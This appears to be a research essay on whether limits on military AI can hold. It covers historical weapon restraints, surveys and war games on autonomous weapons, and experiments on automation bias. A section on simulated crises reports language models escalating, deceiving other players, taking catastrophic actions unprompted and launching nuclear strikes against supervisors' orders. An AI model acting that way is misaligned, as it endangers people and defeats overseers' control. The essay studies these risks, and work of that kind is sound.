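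Britain thought the sinking was a deliberate breach and adopted defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the rules. German submariners cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack freely. By October Germany had largely dropped its limits on attacking British shipping, and Britain did the same for German shipping the following spring.

A British captain with a similar chance acted very differently. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

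Legro attributes the contrast to the Royal Navy's faith in battleships and its low opinion of submarine attacks on trade. Until the late 1930s, he notes, the navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, an island country that depended on shipping, yet it did not seriously consider a submarine blockade. This is a good reply to the objection that Britain had less need of such attacks because its surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas. But the *Salmon*'s escape also supports Lamberth and Scharre, because obeying the rule made the submarine lose its target and exposed it to attack.

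Fear of retaliation did little to preserve this limit on submarine attacks on merchant ships, partly because Germany had much less to lose. Britain depended on its merchant fleet, while Germany had few ships left at sea for British submarines to sink.

### The bombing of cities

The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities, although its drafters did not foresee how little defences would do against bombers. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany agreed to spare civilians and undefended cities. Lamberth and Scharre describe what followed as a chain of retaliation. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared Britain would bomb German ones. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A rule that armed forces can break by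 accident is hard to keep, because sooner or later they will break it.

Legro's account starts three months earlier, with events that fit reciprocity less well. On the night of 11 May, British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without permission from the government, which did not approve a bombing campaign against Germany until four days later. Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, but it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had panicked during the battle for France, or that the RAF had acted on its own.

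The German air force existed mainly to support the army, and its commanders doubted that bombing civilians would break their morale. Hitler also wanted peace with Britain so that he could turn east. Legro accepts this as part of the explanation but points out that the restraint continued after the hope of peace had ended.

The twelve German aircraft that bombed London did light damage and killed four people, so there was good reason to suspect a mistake. Churchill still called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set off for Berlin. He had been asking about a raid on Berlin since July, with 1 September as the planning date. RAF leaders had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's will to fight, and in 1940 they had few other ways to attack Germany.

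Some historians think Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's airfields and towards London. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, though he admits the available records don't settle why Britain escalated. It was also unclear which cities could lawfully be bombed. Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and historians still argue about whether those cities were "defended" and therefore lawful targets. This gave each government a lot of freedom to decide which attacks to count as violations.

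### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, recount that militaries in roughly thirty countries had taken an interest in lasers since the 1960s, and that in 1986 Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross supplied expert evidence. Supporters had to overcome the argument that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. They stressed that the injury was sudden and incurable, and that blinded veterans would need lifelong care.

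Armies gave up very little under the ban on blinding lasers. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and even the "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it regulates a weapon's purpose without limiting its power. No major service had built its plans around blinding the enemy. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states may find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces rely on it.

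Low military value is therefore the simplest explanation for why the ban on blinding lasers has held. The ban has not yet been tested in a major war in which one side broke it. In a note to their CNAS report, Lamberth and Scharre suspect that if armies used lasers for other purposes and accidentally blinded soldiers, deliberate blinding would soon follow.

### Fear of a reply and military culture

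Legro compared his explanation, military culture, with three others: the confusion of battle, the security dilemma, and a general tendency of armed forces to escalate. Culture correctly predicted all seven Second World War outcomes he examined, while none of the others predicted more than three. However, he developed and tested his explanation on the same cases, and he did not include fear of retaliation among the alternatives. He mostly set strategic calculation aside because he was studying escalation that governments had not wanted. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995) extends the claim by arguing that military cultures shaped what each country wanted more than the balance of power or international norms did.

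The best evidence for reciprocity is James Morrow's study, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always broke it too. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy's violation, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". By that standard, Germany's silence in May 1940 was unusual.

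The two findings are compatible. A government retaliates once it decides that its enemy has broken a limit, and Legro's cases suggest that the armed services influence this decision. Whether officers treat an incident as an attack or accept that it was an accident will depend on whether they want to use the weapon. If this holds for military AI, a limit on autonomous weapons would be fragile wherever a service had already organised its way of fighting around them.

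These cases show that enemies in a total war can leave a usable weapon unused for years, and that states that have signed a rule on submarines can abandon it within months. Four cases are too few to estimate the odds that a new limit will hold, and they are not independent tests, because three come from one war and mostly involve the same two governments.

Historians may also judge a weapon's military value in hindsight, because a weapon that states gave up easily looks unimportant afterwards. With half a dozen factors to choose from, they can explain almost any outcome. For example, they can attribute the failure of limits on submarines to complicated rules, and the success of missile treaties that were also complicated to the small number of parties. Both explanations may be right, but it is hard to say what result would have shown them to be wrong.

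### How far AI resembles these weapons

Lamberth and Scharre see the closest parallel to AI in the weapons of the industrial age. The leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on them, with modest results. A ban on all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states promising not to use industry in war. But those states did limit particular products of industry, such as gas shells and exploding bullets, without restricting civilian chemistry or engines. Uncertainty about what counted as a submarine or an aeroplane was seldom the reason limits failed.

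Autonomous weapons seem closer in military value to submarines and bombers than to blinding lasers. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists speed, efficiency and fewer casualties among soldiers as the reasons militaries want them. Lamberth and Scharre add that hype may make governments unwilling to rule out uses whose value they don't yet know.

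The larger difference is that a violation would be hard to recognise. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one steered by an operator. A state that wants to answer violations in kind may therefore miss some, or retaliate when none occurred. If Legro is right about how armed forces treat unclear incidents, their preferences would matter even more.

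Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features of weapons that rivals can observe. States worried about drone swarms that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, just as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles and not only the nuclear-armed ones. Such a ban would be clear, but it would also cover the remotely controlled drones that many armies now rely on, and states seldom give up weapons they depend on. A more modest proposal is to set rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent incidents at sea. Rivals could observe whether the ships complied, although a software update could change the ships' behaviour overnight.

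Frank Sauer, a researcher in Munich, belongs to one of the groups that founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that negotiators wasted years trying to define autonomous weapons as a category, because autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could acquire. He proposes a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, especially when a weapon selects and attacks a target. He believes states have reason to accept this duty because the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh the military benefits.

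Rosert and Sauer also criticise the campaign for copying its predecessors. Landmines harm civilians indiscriminately by their nature, but it is less clear that autonomous weapons must break the laws of war. Rosert and Sauer would instead base the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, is willing to exempt defensive systems that protect people by firing only at incoming munitions. Like the exemption for dazzlers, this exemption would let armed forces keep weapons they value highly.

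Like the submarine rules, a duty of human control would permit the weapon but require a slower and sometimes more dangerous way of using it. Rules of this kind have usually failed in war. A ban on machines that choose people as their targets would be almost as simple as "no gas", but rivals would still struggle to tell whether anyone was breaking it.

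## Surveys and war games on responses to a rival's weapons

The historical cases rarely show what a government would have done if its rival had behaved differently. Survey experiments come closer to answering this. Researchers tell some people that a rival is building autonomous weapons, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' answers. In a war game, players act out a crisis and their opponents react to what they do.

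If people reason like states in an assurance game, they should support a weapon more after learning that a rival has deployed it and less after learning that the rival has held back. Researchers have mostly studied responses to news of deployment.

### American opinion when a rival builds first

In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 per cent of American adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported stronger opposition among military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military, and the strongest opposition among troops on active duty.

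Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm such opposition was. He put a similar question to a convenience sample, chosen for ease of recruitment and not representative of the country. Of those given no further information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying them.

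In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected to Horowitz's method. She argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had given respondents only information that favoured the weapons. He had not asked them to imagine robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians, although her own respondents had raised such fears without prompting. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that most people know little about these weapons and form their views from what politicians and campaigners tell them. He said he had left out a condition in which the weapons performed worse, since Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them.

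Carpenter and Horowitz were arguing mainly about whether autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war. Carpenter has a good case for using neutral questions to study that. But a survey of how a rival's conduct changes opinion has to tell people about the rival, so Horowitz's approach suits this question better. Carpenter's complaint about one-sidedness still applies, because an experiment that only describes rivals as building the weapons can't show how opinion changes when they stop.

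Later polls with larger samples give a better estimate of the effect's size. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent when Gallup asked about a case in which other nations developed them first. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and the share who strongly supported the weapons rose by 13 points to 25 per cent. The Axios headline mentions China, but Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about other nations in general.

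Brookings researchers had found almost the same shift in an earlier poll of adult internet users. Thirty per cent thought AI should be developed for warfare and 39 per cent thought it should not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing it, 45 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent were against. In both polls, opponents led by nine points at first, and supporters led by 20 or 21 points when the question involved a rival.

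The Gallup figures allow a rough estimate of how many people support the weapons only because of a rival. If nobody became less supportive on hearing about other nations, 39 per cent of Americans supported the weapons in both cases, 32 per cent opposed them in both, and only about one in seven moved to support because of the rival. That shift is enough to turn a minority into a majority, but many people kept their moral qualms.

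The share of people who would support building these weapons only if rivals did may be higher than the survey suggests. Gallup's first question left respondents to guess what other countries were doing. Many probably already assumed that rivals were building these weapons, since 87 per cent thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within two decades. Support might have been well below 39 per cent if respondents had been told that rivals had stopped, but the published results include no such question.

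*AI on the Battlefield?*, by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support for the weapons rose whether those countries were rivals or allies. An ally's weapon doesn't threaten the United States, so respondents may have taken the news as a sign that the weapons worked or had become normal. If so, imitation could explain some of what looks like a response to danger in the other polls.

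### Support for limits that rivals share

Americans who want to match a rival's weapons may still prefer that nobody had them. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey of 1,202 adults from July and August 2025. Respondents considered a treaty that would let weapons use AI to find and lock onto a target but require a human to decide whether to fire. A UN agency would inspect members' weapons. Respondents read two arguments for the treaty and two against it before judging it.

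Seventy-four per cent wanted the United States to work for the treaty, with almost equal support among Republicans (75 per cent) and Democrats (77 per cent). All respondents had read an argument against the treaty, which warned that countries and terrorist groups that refused to sign, or that signed and cheated, would gain an advantage over those that complied. Sixty per cent found that argument convincing, but 81 per cent were convinced by the argument for the treaty, that weapons able to operate fully on their own are too risky. At least 41 per cent therefore found both convincing, which suggests that many had some doubts about their final view.

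The proposed treaty included inspections, so respondents did not have to rely on a rival's word, but real states might well refuse inspections. The survey also doesn't show how many Americans would support the treaty if Russia or China stayed outside it, since the text said only that members would pressure other countries to ban the weapons. The Program for Public Consultation recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, and 7.9 per cent of those invited responded.

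DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel found something similar in an experiment. News about competition from other countries made people more supportive of the weapon but did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

These survey answers are consistent with either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in whether a side would still want to deploy its weapons once its rival has held back. A respondent who favours a treaty might still want the United States to deploy if China gave up its weapons first and no treaty prevented deployment. A pollster would have to ask about that case to tell the two games apart.

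Some Americans also support limits on their own government's use of AI when no treaty is involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon barred the use of a model made by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the model be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That March, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned a poll of 2,200 adults. ARI's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) combines the two issues in its headline result, which makes it weaker evidence about weapons alone. Respondents may have been thinking more about surveillance of themselves than about a war with China.

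### Doubts about the weapon itself

A second group of experiments concerns reliability. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a commander who had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one in a UN-mandated campaign against insurgents. Each person received one of five randomly assigned versions of the story, which differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in who would be responsible if civilians died.

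Most people disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support for it rose quickly when they read that it was even slightly less likely than the remote-controlled drone to hit the wrong target. A statement that military commanders would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no clear difference. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity, the objection that Rosert and Sauer consider strongest, increased opposition.

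The result on responsibility is surprising because opponents of autonomous weapons often raise the issue. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, about 53 per cent of opponents agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable, while 42 per cent were worried about technical failures. People may well believe both, but the experiment suggests that the fear of errors affects their choice more. An army could therefore weaken public resistance by making its drones more reliable or by persuading people that they are.

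Public doubt about control can therefore restrain deployment, but people seem to want the machine to make fewer mistakes than a person, rather than meet a fixed standard of safety. Evidence that human operators are unreliable could then increase support for autonomy. The insurgents in the experiment's scenario had no autonomous weapons, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a less accurate drone if a rival army already had one.

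Military officers have more influence over deployment than the public does. In October 2023, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges took part in an experiment about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust in the AI depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations, which suggests that they wouldn't accept or reject such systems across the board. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite surveys that also indicate an aversion to the weapons among AI and machine-learning researchers, who might build them. Neither finding shows whether these groups would change their minds about deployment if a rival held back.

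### Opinion outside the United States

The longest series of international polls shows steady opposition to lethal autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that 61 per cent of respondents opposed them and 22 per cent supported them in December 2018, compared with 56 and 24 per cent in a similar poll nearly two years earlier. The figures across 28 countries were 62 and 21 per cent by December 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned that survey. Its questions covered weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but did not mention what other countries might do.

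A dangerous neighbour does not seem to be enough to make people want these weapons. In 2018, support was highest in India (50 per cent) and Israel (41 per cent), which both have dangerous neighbours. But 74 per cent of South Koreans were opposed, one of the highest figures anywhere, although their country borders a nuclear-armed enemy.

A newer survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), found more acceptance. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield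 without human intervention".

The automatic defence system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. This doesn't necessarily mean that people have changed their minds since the earlier polls, because Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds much less alarming than a robot that hunts people. They expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

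Among the attitudes examined, the belief that AI benefits society had by far the strongest link with support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. The link with views of particular rivals was much weaker. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, each point less trust in Russia went with only about 0.05 more points of support. Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, including Taiwan.

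People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some respondents may think AI is dangerous and conclude that their own country needs it because its enemies will have it, which would be the security dilemma at the level of individual opinion. They also suggest that people who know more about AI may see both its benefits and its dangers. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

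The four-country experiment in *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, is more useful for identifying causes. The researchers gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China different information about targeting errors, and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, the institute behind the study, information about errors had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

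These results limit what can be concluded from the American polls. Having a state as an enemy did not increase support for the weapons, but hearing that other countries were building them did. What a rival does with the technology may matter more than how hostile it is. That would make self-restriction easier, because hostile states can agree to limit a weapon more easily than they can become friends. But nobody has yet shown that a rival's weapons have the same effect on opinion in China, and an agreement between the United States and China would need continued support in both countries.

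### War games with human players

In a war game, unlike a survey, a player who gives machines more freedom has to deal with the opponent's reaction. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, used a war game set in a future confrontation in East Asia.

Wong and colleagues distinguished between whether humans or machines make the decisions and whether humans are physically present in dangerous places. A warship can have a crew on board while its computers decide when to fire, and an uncrewed ship can wait for orders from people on land. The mix on each side affects how the other interprets an attack. Sinking an uncrewed ship kills nobody, so a government may be able to leave the attack unanswered. For the same reason, they concluded that crewed forces may deter better.

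During the game, players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended. This dynamic is close to the game of chicken, and polls miss the motive behind it. A government might hand decisions to machines so that its rival notices, even if it would rather keep its own officers in charge.

The game shows how such a crisis could unfold, but not how often it would unfold that way. A survey of 1,202 people collects separate answers and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whereas players in a war game react to one another, so one game with dozens of players is closer to a single observation. A cautious player in a key role might have changed the ending. The players also knew that nobody would die, which could make them more willing than real commanders to escalate or to try unfamiliar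 weapons.

### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many more times if language models replace the human players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, each model played the leader of a country and could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare.

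*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulated the teams' discussions and choices. The experts and the models agreed on much of the general approach but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Changes in the scenario also significantly affected the models' choices.

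Newer models have not been reliably less aggressive. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve models, including Claude 3.5, o1 and o3-mini. According to Fujimoto and Benz, models deceived others and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Such disobedience would add to commanders' doubts about whether they can control AI.

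In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, featured in nearly all the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

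There are good reasons not to assume that real leaders would behave like Payne's models. If they did, threats would be a poor way to limit a rival's deployment. A model loses nothing by ordering a nuclear strike in a simulation, and its training data includes histories, strategy books and fiction in which crises are dramatic. The instructions and the list of available moves also affect its choices. Running the same model a hundred times shows how that model behaves under those instructions, not how a hundred governments would behave. Companies have also released newer models since Payne's test.

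The simulations are more directly relevant to military AI that advises leaders. If an army used a similar model for decision support, the model's aggressive advice could affect a real crisis, especially if tired officers were inclined to accept it.

### Matching more than mutual restraint

On balance, these surveys and games provide better evidence that people match a rival's deployment than that they match its restraint. In the two American polls that asked directly, more respondents were opposed than in favor, but a rival's progress reversed that balance. An experiment by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel found an effect in the same direction. Players in RAND's game used autonomy to signal to their opponents, whose presence gave them a reason to use more of it.

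Support for the treaty is the best evidence on the other side, since it shows that many Americans would accept a limit if rivals also accepted it and inspectors could check compliance. It is still unknown whether they would hold back if a rival did so without verification. A simple experiment could test this by telling one group that China had deployed autonomous weapons, a second that it had kept them out of service, and a third that inspectors had confirmed it had kept them out of service. Officers and officials in both countries would be harder to survey, but their answers would be better evidence of what governments might do.

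## Experiments on how well people supervise machines

In the survey experiments, support for an autonomous drone rose once people believed it made fewer mistakes than a human operator. Armies that have a person review a machine's output assume that the person will catch many of its mistakes. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people wrong advice from a machine and counting how often they follow it.

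### How supervision fails

Suppose an officer spends a twelve-hour shift approving or rejecting targets that a decision-support system proposes. The first fifty look right, so the officer gradually stops studying the images and relies on the system. This is automation bias. It can lead the officer to approve a target that the system got wrong (an error of commission) or overlook a threat because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Consistent accuracy can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

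An officer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement. This tendency is called algorithm aversion.

People are also bad at staying attentive while watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Supervising a reliable weapon is a similar job, since almost nothing the weapon does requires a response.

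If the weapon goes wrong, the supervisor may have to take over within seconds. A pilot who has been steering a drone knows where it is and what it was about to do, but a supervisor who has only been watching must work this out first. Sometimes it is safer not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

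People also lose skills they rarely use, including those they need to judge a machine's work. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research suggesting that relying on AI can erode people's ability to do the work themselves. It quotes Pierre Vandier, a French admiral and senior NATO commander, saying that officers need to be able to critique what AI shows them.

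Even an alert and skilled reviewer can't check much in a few seconds, and some choices never reach the reviewer. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which an AI system narrows a commander's options before the commander knows there was anything to decide. An officer can reject a bad target on the screen but can't choose a better one that the system left out.

Most controlled experiments with military themes concern errors of commission. Researchers know much less about how often weapon crews miss things on long watches, or how well they take over from a machine.

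### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which had about 9,000 adult participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by looking at features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

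After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was correct.

After receiving advice from an AI, people who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

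Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and the curve shows how much people relied on AI rather than how often they relied on it too much. It is also less certain for the participants who knew most about AI, because only 25 answered both factual questions about it correctly. But knowledge did seem to help people who had done badly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the accuracy with which they used its advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

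Ability at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. Harder rounds raised the rate by three or four percentage points.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were about the same age and had attended university. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when it had finished testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

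Military education may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that. The cadets were better at the task from the start, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for civilians. They also took part three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but cadets and civilians probably differed in other ways.

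They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4 and 45.1 per cent of the time). These figures are harder to trust, because the cadets' percentage is a share of 516 cases, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it, which isn't aversion to AI.

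### When people can't check the answer

People deferred far more in an experiment that left them unsure of what they had seen. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants answered from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

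The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 participants, they reversed their answers 67 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had told participants it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since even a machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

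Participants had some reason to change their minds, since they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, couldn't look at the image again and never learned who had been right. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was better at the task than they were.

Participants in an Australian experiment had much better evidence of their own. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee officers to watch clips and decide whether to shoot a person who might be armed. Some clips had correct labels of the kind an AI system would produce, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 trainees who saw clear footage, or on those of 27 others who saw darker, blurred footage.

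These trainees relied on their own view of the clips, sometimes too much. Most of their mistakes came in clips with an oddly shaped camera or a rifle, and correct labels did not clearly help. They also remained confident when they were wrong. The blurred version had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect.

The contrast suggests that people defer to a machine when they can't check its answer and rely on their own judgment when they can. This is awkward for armies, because they most want AI for work that people can't easily check, such as finding patterns in thousands of hours of drone video.

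*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. Its two experiments used a detailed replica of a targeting system and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. He also reports no evidence of automation bias.

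That result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But it doesn't show how many wrong recommendations soldiers would catch, because people can distrust a machine more than an analyst and still approve most of what either proposes. Shereshevsky himself warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

### Why a pair can do worse than the machine

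A supervisor who catches some errors may introduce others by overruling the machine when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured the net effect across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, comparing people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. Few experiments concerned weapons, but most involved choosing between fixed options, as a target reviewer does.

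Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

How well people and AI performed together depended strongly on which was better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

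Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are worse than the AI may overrule it in the wrong cases. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined, as a human in the loop does.

Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the pattern matches their earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

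These results favour the view that armies should reduce human involvement as machines improve. However, the comparison assumes that someone knows whether the human or the machine is better. An experimenter knows this after the experiment, but an army starting a war against an enemy with new decoys and camouflage may not. An average score may also count a missed target and a dead civilian as equally serious errors.

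### An illustration with 100 targets

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the 90 correct targets, leaving 85.5 on average, and catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, leaving 7. Of the 92.5 approved targets, 7.6 per cent are wrong. If the reviewer instead catches 90 per cent of the wrong targets, only 1 of the 86.5 approved targets is wrong, or 1.2 per cent.

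Suppose a reviewer finds 30 per cent of the remaining errors in each minute of checking. After t minutes, the reviewer has found a fraction 1 − 0.7ᵗ of all the errors.

| Time per target | Wrong targets caught | Errors among approved targets | Time to review 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 10% | None |
| 30 seconds | 16% | 8.9% | 50 minutes |
| 1 minute | 30% | 7.6% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
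| 2 minutes | 51% | 5.4% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| About 6.5 minutes | 90% | 1.2% | Nearly 11 hours |

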